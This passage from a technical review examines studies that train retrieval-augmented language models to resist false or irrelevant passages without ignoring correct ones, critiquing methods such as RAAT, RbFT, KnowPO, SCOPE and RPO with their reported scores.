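A model trained on invented facts may memorize them. Li and colleagues asked the trained models the same questions without passages and found little sign of this. The largest increase was in the smaller T5, whose closed-book answers matched the invented ones 7.2% of the time, up from 6.1%.

KAFT requires a separate training set for each model, because models' closed-book answers differ. More seriously, it has no defense against a relevant but false passage, such as the report about Kelly. It makes models better at following passages, which is only half of selective trust. Zhang and colleagues later compared KAFT with their own preference-training method in *KnowPO*.

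### Three methods reported to work without a loss

Later studies used smaller training sets and openly available models, and reported better robustness with no loss on good passages. Three of them are *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023), *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), and *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Like noisy fine-tuning, all three train the model to give the true answer however bad the passages are.

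| Study | Model | What the model sees in the worst training examples | Exact-match score with good passages, before and after | Use of passages that contradict memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | One passage from another question | 39.0–41.0% → 45.7% | No separate test |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | A correct passage beside a counterfactual one | 51.8% → 83.1% | Only as noise beside a correct passage |
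| Tu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Five bad passages and no good one | 43.8% → 48.4% | Only as passages to resist |
| Tu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Five bad passages and no good one | 41.8% → 45.4% | Only as passages to resist |

The studies are evidence against a broad loss of reading ability. However, none of these scores isolates questions where a correct passage contradicts the model's memory, so the studies did not test whether training makes models ignore such passages.

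#### Yoran and colleagues: a mixture of search results

Yoran and colleagues trained on 1,000 Natural Questions examples. Each question came with the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. For the August question about the Democratic candidate, the target answer would be Harris whichever of the three passages it came with.

They also trained a version on top results only. When given the top result in the test, it scored 46.3%, against 45.7% for the version trained on the mixture. With random passages, it scored 31.4%, against 33.8% for the mixture version. Training on the mixture thus lowered the score on good passages by about half a point, roughly the size of the variation between training runs. This comparison is more informative than the one with the untrained model because both versions had the same amount of training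 on the task.

Fine-tuning without passages is enough to produce much of the improvement over the untrained model. A version trained this way scored 42.8% when given the top retrieved result, and its closed-book score rose from 29.6% to 34.1%. To account for this, the scores below show how much passages add to closed-book performance. The trained closed-book scores come from the version trained without passages.

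| Dataset | Untrained, no passage → top result | Added by passages | Trained, no passage → top result | Added by passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 → 41.0 | +11.4 | 34.1 → 45.7 | +11.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 → 56.0 | +24.0 | 42.2 → 66.9 | +24.7 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 → 62.1 | −3.5 | 69.8 → 70.1 | +0.3 |

At first this looks like good evidence that the trained model uses passages just as well as before. But the amount that passages add is a difference between two effects:

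$$\text{added by passages} = \text{wrong answers corrected} - \text{right answers spoiled}$$

Robustness training is meant to reduce the number of correct answers that retrieved passages spoil. If it succeeds and the net gain from retrieval stays the same, the model may also be correcting fewer of its mistakes. Suppose that passages correct 16% of answers and spoil 5% before training, then correct 13% and spoil 2% afterwards. The net gain is 11 points both times, but the model has lost almost a fifth of its corrections. Yoran and colleagues' scores don't show whether this happened, but counting corrected and spoiled answers separately would.

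If training had made the model ignore correct passages very often, its score would have dropped visibly. The same paper tests a filter that discards a passage unless a second model judges that it supports the answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions each take several lookups, the filter cut the untrained model's score with top results from 56.0% to 39.9%. Yoran and colleagues inspected cases where the filter had rejected a helpful passage, and in about half of them the passage did support the answer. The trained model scored 66.9% on the same dataset, so it does not reject passages on anything like that scale.

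Yoran and colleagues also removed training questions that GPT-3, a much larger model, couldn't answer, to avoid teaching their models to make things up. This may have protected the model, because it should have removed many questions whose answers were in neither the passage nor the model's memory. Those questions were probably the harmful ones in Li and colleagues' experiments. The filter can't have removed all of them, because Llama-2-13B has less stored knowledge than GPT-3.

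#### Fang and colleagues: training on the hardest noise

Fang and colleagues make four versions of each training question. One has only a passage with the correct answer, and the others add an irrelevant passage, a related but unhelpful one, or a counterfactual one. At each step the method, called RAAT, calculates the loss on all four and trains mainly on the version with the highest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}_{\max} - \mathcal{L}_{\min})^2$$

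The second term penalizes uneven performance across the four versions. A separate part of the loss trains the model to recognize which kind of noise is present. The method mostly selected related and counterfactual passages, the kinds of noise that the untrained models handled worst.

Every input contains the correct answer, so this is only a partial form of noisy fine-tuning. The model never has to produce an answer that its passages don't support, and the training data lacks the most harmful kind of example from Li and colleagues' experiments.

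RAAT raised Llama-2-7B's exact-match score from 38.4% to 82.1% when a counterfactual passage accompanied the correct one, and from 51.8% to 83.1% with the correct passage alone. Part of this improvement comes from giving answers in the expected form. The second gain is 31 points by exact match but 22 by F1, which gives credit for partial word matches. Training only on correct passages gave 74.0% with the correct passage alone, so adding noise to the training data seemed to improve ordinary reading too. But RAAT calculates four losses for every question, and ordinary training on all four versions had already reached 80.2%, so some of the benefit could come from seeing each question more often.

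Another problem with the counterfactual test is how Fang and colleagues made the false passage. They took another passage that contained the correct answer and replaced that answer. If one passage names Harris and the other names Kelly, and both are otherwise plausible, the model could choose by noticing signs of editing, such as a name that doesn't fit the rest of the text, or by preferring the passage that agrees with its memory. Either method would score well in this test because the edited passage is always false.

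Real conflicts could turn out differently. A search in August 2024 might return the Harris report and an older article that calls Biden the presumptive nominee, with no signs of editing in either. A model that settles disagreements by memory would choose the older article. Fang and colleagues found that after RAAT training, the model's internal representations of inputs with a counterfactual passage were far from those of all other inputs. The model had learned to detect something about these passages, but the test doesn't show whether it would also treat a surprising but correct passage as counterfactual.

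#### Tu and colleagues: when every passage is bad

RbFT comes closest to the conditions under which overcorrection seems likely. Tu and colleagues replaced retrieved passages with bad ones at rates from 20% to 100%, so in some training examples all five were bad. The model had to label each passage as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant or incorrect, and also give the true answer. In June, for example, a model given five invented reports about Kelly would be trained to answer "Biden".

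When all five passages were counterfactual, the trained Llama gave the true answer 33.8% of the time, up from 9.0% before training. This was also higher than the 26.5% the untrained model scored without any passages. Tu and colleagues suggest that even unhelpful text can help a model recall what it knows.

This is an impressive result for robustness, but training also rewarded the model for overruling five passages that agree. Outside a deliberate attack, agreement between several independent sources is usually a good reason to give up a remembered answer. For example, a model asked in August should accept five reports that Harris has replaced Biden. RbFT does not deliberately include training examples in which the model's memory is wrong, all the passages contradict it, and the target answer follows the passages. The original search results probably provide some such examples by chance,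 which may limit the damage.

The model might instead have learned to recognize how the false passages were written. For both training and testing, Tu and colleagues had a small Llama model invent a wrong answer and then rewrite every passage to fit it. If the trained model relies on traces of this rewriting, it should still accept genuine reports but would be less protected against false passages from another source.

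Tu and colleagues' tests of the separate tasks contain a small sign of a general loss. Their scores with the original search results were:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 41.8% |
| Answering from bad passages only | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Labeling bad passages, and answering from the original ones | 49.7% | 45.5% |
| Full RbFT | 48.4% | 45.4% |

Training on question answering normally raises these scores, as it did in Yoran and colleagues' experiment. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, training only to answer from bad passages left both models scoring slightly lower than before. The drops are small enough to be chance, and the paper doesn't test whether they are significant. But if Llama's whole 1.1-point drop came from conflicts that make up 20% of the questions, its score on those questions would have fallen by 5.5 points.

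The last two rows can be compared more closely because they differ only in whether the answering task used bad passages. Using them lowered Llama's score with the original results by 1.3 points, but raised its score against five counterfactual passages from 22.7% to 33.8%. Qwen's score with the original results fell by 0.1 points. That is a good trade on ordinary questions, but it is unknown how much of the loss came from cases where the correct passage was surprising.

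### Do stronger models need this training?

As models improve, they may become good enough at ignoring bad passages that special training adds little. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models in up to eight ways and compared their scores on four question-answering datasets. During testing, the models received the top five search results. The exact-match scores below are averages over the four datasets.

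| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, a few examples in the prompt | 2.2% | 34.8% |
| Top search result | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 40.7% | 47.8% |
| Random choice from the search results | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Passage from another question | 39.8% | 45.9% |
| RAAT | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| IRM, which penalizes uneven performance across kinds of passage | 46.7% | 46.9% |

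The elaborate IRM method was well ahead for Llama-2-7B, but for Llama-3-8B, simply training on the top result was best, and RAAT was almost five points behind. Ding and colleagues suggest that when a model is already robust, the extra constraints interfere with learning from clean, relevant passages. If so, RAAT lowers ordinary scores, an effect that didn't appear in Fang and colleagues' own test, which always included a correct passage.

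The row for passages from another question is the most informative for the base-rate argument. No passage in that training set was chosen for its relevance, so $r$ was close to zero, and a model that treated all passages alike should have learned to answer from memory. Yet Llama-3-8B scored only 3.3 points lower than when it trained on top results, and 11 points higher than before training. Passages from other questions may be easy to recognize as off topic, so the model could have learned to ignore them and still read the relevant passages in the test, as the argument about cues predicts. Or it could have come to rely less on passages in general, while practice at the task made up for the loss. Closed-book scores would help to separate these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include them.

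Ding and colleagues conclude that developers of strong models can use simpler training, including training on randomly chosen retrieved passages. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Models with up to 3 billion parameters did best when trained on passages that contained the answer, while randomly chosen passages worked better for larger models. The researchers attribute this to larger models' better question-answering ability and greater robustness.

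But another possible reason is that larger models know more answers, so ignoring a passage lowers their accuracy less on ordinary questions. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models were also more likely to keep their own answer when a passage contradicted it, as did Li and colleagues. A method that weakened a large model's use of passages could therefore look harmless, or even helpful, on the scores that Ding and colleagues compare.

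Simpler training methods also fine-tune on noisy passages. Some use the top search result, which sometimes lacks the answer, and others use a random result, which lacks it more often. In both cases, the model is trained to give the true answer. Longpre and colleagues found that worse passages increased reliance on memory in essentially this setup. Ding and colleagues provide good evidence that complicated methods bring smaller gains on stronger models, but their main comparison doesn't test whether simple methods are less likely to teach models to ignore surprising correct passages.

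### Why the findings seem to disagree

Longpre et al. and Li et al. found that training with noisy passages makes models rely too much on memory, while the later studies found that it makes them more accurate. The findings are compatible because the earlier studies tested conflicts between passages and memory, while the later ones mostly tested ordinary questions or passages that the model should ignore. Li et al. saw both outcomes in one experiment. Their two versions of PaLM 540B, one trained with noisy fine-tuning and the other with KAFT, scored similarly on regular passages but very differently on conflicts.

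The training targets also explain part of the difference, although all three later methods use the true answer. The difference seems to depend on how often that answer is missing from both the passages and the model's memory. Fang and colleagues always include a passage with the answer, and Yoran and colleagues remove many of the questions that a model wouldn't know. Tu and colleagues do neither when they replace all five passages, so their method seems the most likely of the three to cause overcorrection, and it is also the one with the small fall in performance on ordinary questions.

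The amount of training may matter as well. Li and colleagues trained T5 XXL for 90,000 steps of 16 examples each, or about 1.4 million examples counting repeats. Yoran and colleagues trained on 1,000 questions five times each, or 5,000 examples. Both they and Tu and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training for less time and on fewer weights gives a model less opportunity to memorize answers. If the later methods don't teach models to ignore correct passages, this could explain why, but nobody has yet shown that they don't, and no study here varied the amount of training while measuring how models handle conflicts.

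The earlier evidence also has a gap, because Longpre et al. and Li et al. measured passage-following with invented facts. Some of the loss in passage-following they measured could be useful resistance to false passages, although Li et al.'s models trained on noisy passages were poor at resisting irrelevant ones.

The missing experiment would take fairly little work because Yoran and colleagues have released their trained models, and Kortukov and colleagues have described a test that uses real passages to correct a model's mistakes. Running that test on Llama-2-13B before and after the training would show whether the model rejects corrections it used to accept. The comparison should also include the version trained only on top results, to separate the effect of bad passages from that of practice.

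## Preference-training experiments on resisting and using context

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one target answer for each input. It makes "Harris" more probable when a passage reports Biden's withdrawal, but no example marks "Biden" as wrong. Zhang and colleagues think this is why fine-tuned models still ignore useful passages or copy from irrelevant ones. Preference training pairs each preferred answer with a rejected one, which also shows the model what to avoid.

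### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, the method that most of these experiments use. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it from a known result. If training maximizes a reward $r$ while penalizing distance from the starting model, the best policy is

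$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. $Z(x)$ cancels when two answers share a prompt, which leaves this loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

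$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

If the prompt is the June question with the false report about Kelly, the preferred answer is "Biden" and the rejected one is "Kelly". At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of "Biden" and dividing that of "Kelly" by ten lowers the loss to 0.55.

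The pair doesn't indicate why "Biden" is better. The model could learn to check a report's date or source, but it could also learn to ignore all passages, or to avoid whatever name a passage suggests. Any of these would lower the loss, so the training data needs other pairs that penalize the last two.

DPO can also train a model to rely more on passages. In *Context-DPO* (2024), the passages are counterfactual, the preferred response follows the passage, and the rejected response gives the real fact. A model trained only on these pairs could satisfy them by following every passage, whether or not it is correct.

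### KnowPO and its two kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues used pairs of both kinds in their method, KnowPO. They fine-tuned two chat models, Baichuan2-7B and Llama2-13B, and then applied DPO. The training data came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading dataset in which people marked some questions as unanswerable from the passage.

Each input contains four passages. In conflict inputs, one passage supports an answer that differs from the closed-book answer, and the other three don't answer the question. The conflicting answer is either the true one or a plausible false one from GPT-4. In irrelevant inputs, none of the four passages answers the question, although two are on a related topic. The running example gives these pairs:

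| Passage | Preferred | Rejected | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report about Harris | Harris | Biden | Contextual ignorance |
| Report about Harris | Harris | Kelly, a possible running mate in the report | Contextual overinclusion |
| Account of 1968 | Biden | Humphrey | Contextual overinclusion |

The Harris–Biden pair discourages the model from answering from memory, while the Biden–Humphrey pair encourages it. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of Harris–Biden to Biden–Humphrey pairs from 0.2 to 5. Raising the ratio made the model follow passages more often but resist noise less well. Above a ratio of 1, passage-following improved more slowly and noise resistance fell faster, so they used equal numbers of each pair.

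This is direct evidence that the mix of training pairs can move a model towards either error. It doesn't show that any ratio caused overcorrection, because Zhang and colleagues describe the trend across ratios but don't say whether the model ever followed passages less than it did before training.

On the SQuAD test, the full method improved both measures. Resisting noise means keeping the closed-book answer when the passages are irrelevant.

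| Training | Baichuan2-7B, follows passage | Baichuan2-7B, resists noise | Llama2-13B, follows passage | Llama2-13B, resists noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 9.8% | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| KAFT | 58.8% | 21.4% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| KnowPO, fine-tuning stage only | 71.1% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| Full KnowPO | 80.6% | 38.8% | 76.1% | 44.6% |
| KnowPO without length matching | 54.5% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% |

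Most of KnowPO's improvement came from its fine-tuning stage. For Llama2-13B, DPO added almost nothing to passage-following. The fine-tuning stage alone did better than KAFT on both measures, so comparing KnowPO with KAFT doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

#### How answer length can teach reliance on memory

The last row of the table shows the effect of a feature unrelated to evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' original pairs, the preferred response was often long and well formatted, while the rejected one was short. Answers from memory also tended to be wordy because the model wrote them, whereas the conflicting answers from the dataset were brief.

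With the 1968 passage, for example, the preferred response might be a full sentence explaining that the passage doesn't help and that the candidate is Biden, and the rejected response might be just "Humphrey". The model can learn to choose the preferred response by favoring long answers, without evaluating the passage. Given the true report about Harris, it would then favor a long answer from memory over a short one from the passage.

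Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the responses as standard sentences of similar length. Without this step, Baichuan2-7B's passage-following rate was 54.5% instead of 80.6%, while its noise resistance was 43.5% instead of 38.8%. Across both models and all three general tests, passage-following was 13 to 26 points lower without length matching, and noise resistance was 5 to 8 points higher.

Even without length matching, Baichuan2-7B followed passages more often than before any training. But its rate was 17 points lower than after fine-tuning alone, so the preference stage probably undid more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. A developer who measured only noise resistance would have chosen the version without length matching. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, although rewriting the responses changed their wording as well as their length.

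KnowPO also weakened the tendency to reject passages that contradict a confident memory, so it may help models accept correct passages that surprise them. But the tendency didn't disappear, and this measurement used only invented facts. The SQuAD test mixes true and invented answers without separating them. The noise in KnowPO's training consists only of irrelevant passages, so nothing in that training discourages the model from believing the false report about Kelly.

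### MIST: the same question with four contexts

In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) train models to resist misleading text and test whether the models can still use correct text. Their benchmark, MIST, has 1,000 questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. They adapted 800 from existing datasets, and annotators wrote the other 200. Each question appears in four versions that differ only in the added context.

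One question is which pack has the lowest price per unit: 8 items for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The answer is the pack of 24.

| Condition | Added context |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Misleading | A solutions PDF marks the pack of 3 |
| Correct | A solutions PDF marks the pack of 24 |
| Irrelevant | The handout is a draft and this entry is missing |

The misleading and correct contexts match in style, type of source and apparent confidence. Some imitate answer keys or lecture notes, and others imitate search results, retrieved documents or a user's opinion. A second annotator checked every item.

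A weak model may get a misleading question wrong simply because it can't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues therefore report a flip rate, which they call SC2W:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions right when clean but wrong when misleading}}{\text{questions right when clean}}$$

They tested 23 models without any extra training, including these from major developers:

| Model | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Flip rate |
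|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% | 76.6% | 97.4% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 24.6% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 98.1% | 39.7% |

All 23 models did worse with misleading contexts, by 17.1 points on average. GPT-5.5's flip rate varied widely with the source of the false answer, from 25.5% for a retrieved document and 18.3% for an answer key to 2.6% for a forum post and zero for a user's belief. Its resistance to pressure from users is therefore weak evidence of how it handles retrieved text.

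Correct contexts raised the scores of all seven models in the table, so the MIST results don't suggest that these models reject good evidence in general. But MIST contains few cases where a correct context contradicts the answer a model gives without help. GPT-5.5 got only 40 of the 1,000 clean questions wrong, so at most 40 correct contexts contradicted its answers.

### Training only on misleading contexts

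Sun and colleagues trained two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their method, SCOPE. They collected questions on which a misleading context had led the model to answer wrongly, and used the model's wrong response as the rejected response in preference training.

The preferred response was usually the model's correct answer to the clean question. When the model had no usable correct answer, Sun and colleagues gave it a note to help it produce one, and left the note out of the training data. They needed the note for 82 of Qwen's 1,393 questions and 887 of Llama's 2,360.

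SCOPE then uses the same pair of responses with all four versions of the question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCOPE}} = \sum_{b} \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_b$$

Here $b$ is one of the four conditions (misleading, clean, correct or irrelevant), $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the DPO loss under that condition, and the weights $\lambda_b$ add up to one. Sun and colleagues set each weight to 0.25.

The experiments compared SCOPE with four alternatives. The first involves no training and only adds a warning to the prompt that the context may be unreliable. The second fine-tunes the model on SCOPE's prompts and preferred responses, but not the rejected ones. The third applies DPO only to misleading contexts. The fourth, on-policy self-distillation, trains the model on responses it generates during training.

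| Llama-3.2-3B | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| DPO, misleading only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| Self-distillation | 63.0% | 51.7% | 73.7% | 63.7% | 34.1% |
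| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

| Qwen3-4B | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 35.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 18.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 19.1% |
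| Self-distillation | 93.2% | 80.3% | 95.9% | 91.2% | 20.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% | 16.3% |

The most important result for overcorrection came from training Llama with DPO on misleading contexts only. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 63.3% with misleading contexts but fell from 78.5% to 56.4% with correct ones. A test with only the clean, misleading and irrelevant versions would have shown improvement on every measure.

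Llama scored 70.9% on clean questions and 14.5 points less with correct contexts. On at least 14.5% of the questions, it was therefore right on its own and wrong when the context supported the right answer. This differs from the danger Sun and colleagues describe, a model that ignores all context, because such a model would have scored about 70.9% with correct contexts too.

A likely explanation is that Llama learned to avoid the answer that the context suggests. In the misleading-only training set that answer is always wrong, so avoiding it lowers the loss even when the model can't solve the problem. In Llama's training set, 38% of the preferred responses depended on the private note, compared with 6% in Qwen's. Some of these responses came from questions that Llama couldn't solve alone, which made it more likely to learn this rule. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they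 could by checking whether Llama's wrong answers are concentrated on questions it couldn't solve alone.

The evidence of overcorrection in Qwen is weak. Its accuracy with correct contexts fell by 2.7 points, from 98.1% to 95.4%, but its clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so training may simply have made it slightly worse at solving problems. Correct contexts added 3.6 points before training and 3.7 afterwards. There is still slight evidence that Qwen became worse at using them, because it made more clean mistakes that they could have corrected, yet its gain barely changed.

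#### Why the comparison may exaggerate the effect

Both kinds of DPO training lasted 300 steps. Misleading-only training used misleading contexts in all of them, while SCOPE used them in about a quarter. The damage to Llama could therefore come from too much training on misleading contexts or from the lack of other kinds. A misleading-only run of 75 steps would help separate these causes.

Each result also comes from a single training run. The 22-point fall is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but another run with a different random seed might produce a smaller one. Sun and colleagues' uncertainty estimates don't cover variation between runs.

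The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, used only Qwen. Removing the correct-context pairs lowered Qwen's accuracy with correct contexts from 98.1% to 96.6%, but its clean accuracy fell by slightly more. Removing the clean or irrelevant pairs had similar effects.

Matching the pairs to the four contexts mattered more. With unmatched and random pairs, accuracy with misleading contexts fell from 80.7% to 72.7%, and the flip rate rose from 16.3% to 23.6%. But without the same tests on Llama, it isn't clear which part of SCOPE prevented the large loss.

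### Does SCOPE teach selective trust?

SCOPE did not reduce accuracy with correct contexts. For Llama, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.0%, while the flip rate fell from 31.5% to 20.6%. For Qwen, accuracy stayed at 98.1%, and the flip rate fell from 35.0% to 16.3%. The simple warning achieved much of the same resistance and lowered accuracy with correct contexts by less than two points for either model.

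It is less clear whether SCOPE teaches a model when to trust its context. The preferred response is the same in all four conditions and usually comes from the clean question. A model that ignored the context and solved the problem would satisfy every preference pair, much like the policy that ignores documents in Xu and colleagues' theorem.

Sun and colleagues argue that the correct and irrelevant contexts penalize a strategy of distrusting everything. These contexts do penalize a model that avoids whatever answer the context suggests, because that answer is sometimes right, but they don't penalize a model that ignores context altogether. To reward using the context, training would need something like paired documents that require different answers to the same question.

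SCOPE's training doesn't require models to use context, but both models kept most of the benefit of correct contexts, at least on MIST. Correct contexts added 9.0 points to Llama's accuracy before training and 8.0 after. For Qwen, they added 3.6 points before and 3.1 after.

These MIST scores are limited evidence about RAG because most of MIST's contexts are short hints, such as a statement that the official key gives 48. Correct and misleading hints look alike, so the model can usually tell them apart only by solving the problem. That works for unit prices, but the model can't work out from memory that Harris replaced Biden and has to get that fact from the passage.

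The correct-context score also mixes two kinds of question:

$$A_{\text{cor}} = C\,s + (1-C)\,w$$

$C$ is accuracy on clean questions, $s$ is the share of the model's right answers that stay right with a correct context, and $w$ is the share of its wrong answers that the context corrects. $w$ is the relevant measure for surprising correct passages, but Sun and colleagues don't report it. Before training, Llama's $w$ was at least 30%, because correct contexts raised its accuracy by 9.0 points and it had been wrong on 30.5% of clean questions. After DPO on misleading contexts only, the scores no longer give a useful lower limit on $w$. The fall in accuracy shows that Llama got questions wrong that it could already answer, but not how often it rejected a correction.

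Sun and colleagues could get the missing figure from the same benchmark by counting how often a correct context turns a wrong clean answer into a right one, before and after training. Qwen gets only 5.5% of clean questions wrong, so they would also need harder questions for that model.

SCOPE also improved results on three other tests, which cover irrelevant details in arithmetic problems, altered arithmetic problems, and agreement with users' mistaken beliefs. None of them measures whether a model uses correct context. On the irrelevant-details test, Llama's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 90.7% after SCOPE and to 90.0% after DPO on misleading contexts only, so this test would not have revealed the damage that DPO did to the model's use of correct context.

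### Correcting wrong answers in conversation

Experiments on persuasion come closer to testing surprising information because they offer the model corrections when its answer is wrong, though the information comes from another speaker rather than a retrieved passage. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two language models discuss trivia questions and used the conversations to build preference pairs. They trained some models only to resist wrong suggestions, others only to accept right ones, and others to do both.

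Half of the test cases paired a correct answer with a wrong suggestion, and the other half paired a wrong answer with a correct suggestion. Models trained only to resist suggestions became too resistant and did poorly on the combined test. Balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. These results, from questions with factual answers, support Sun and colleagues' central claim.

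However, balanced training produced somewhat less resistance than training only to resist. On a separate misinformation test, Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims 60.8% of the time before training, 15.1% after training only to resist, and 22.7% after balanced training.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds. When Llama-3.1-70B was trained only to resist, its trivia accuracy before anyone challenged its answers averaged 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points. The untrained model scored 73.1%, and the balanced model averaged 73.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the smaller models in SCOPE's experiments vary as much, another run of misleading-only DPO could have given a very different result.

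Balanced training also doesn't guarantee that a model will accept surprising facts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained models changed their answer when they gave the suggested answer a high probability and their current one a low probability. That works for a forgotten piece of trivia, but a model that gives a high probability to Biden being the candidate could still reject Harris because it gives the new answer a low probability.

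In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested responses to corrections and to misleading claims separately, correcting a model only when its first answer was wrong and misleading it only when that answer was right. After three rounds of persuasion on knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B had accepted misleading claims almost as often as corrections (96.7% versus 98.7%).

Tan and colleagues then applied DPO with pairs that reward resisting false claims and pairs that reward accepting corrections. On safety questions, accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. They report that this training improved both resistance and receptiveness, while training only to resist did not improve both. Their corrections begin by stating the right answer, so accepting one takes less reading than finding an unexpected fact in a long passage.

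### Retrieval Preference Optimization

Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, use real retrieval conflicts but worry about the opposite problem. They argue that DPO keeps a model too close to its starting point, and so leaves it inclined to trust retrieved passages even when its memory is right. Their method, Retrieval Preference Optimization (RPO), adds a term for the retrieved text $D$ inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss:

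$$\pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D \mid x)}$$

$|D|$ is the length of the text. The sign is positive when the preferred answer comes from the passages and negative when it comes from memory. Training therefore raises the probability of useful passages given the question and lowers that of harmful ones. Yan and colleagues expect this to teach the model to assess passages as it answers.

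They collected questions that the model answered wrongly from memory but correctly with passages, and questions that it answered correctly from memory but wrongly with passages. They kept questions of the first kind only if the passages contained the correct answer. Their training set therefore includes real, correct passages that contradict the model's answer from memory, which MIST's short hints only approximate.

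When every retrieved passage in a test was wrong, RPO raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 18.6% to 23.5%, while ordinary DPO reached only 19.3%. This modest gain shows that even training meant to reduce overtrust can leave much of it in place. DPO's small effect here is consistent with the large change in Llama-3.2-3B, because Yan and colleagues' pairs reward using good passages as well as rejecting bad ones.

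Yan and colleagues report no loss of accuracy with valid passages. Accuracy with ordinary search results rose on all four of their datasets, including from 48.8% to 55.8% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They also grouped the PopQA questions by whether the model's memory agreed with the retrieved passages, and accuracy rose in every group, including those where the two conflicted. However, the PopQA questions they used were about obscure subjects, where the model's memory is probably weak. Passages that contradict a strong memory, as the Harris report does, would be a harder test.

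## Reinforcement learning and distillation experiments

DPO usually trains a model on pairs of answers that researchers collected beforehand, while reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation train it on answers it writes during training.

In reinforcement learning from answer rewards, the model writes several answers to the same input, and a rule scores each one, for example 1 if it matches the dataset's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

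$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, with a limit on the size of each change. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

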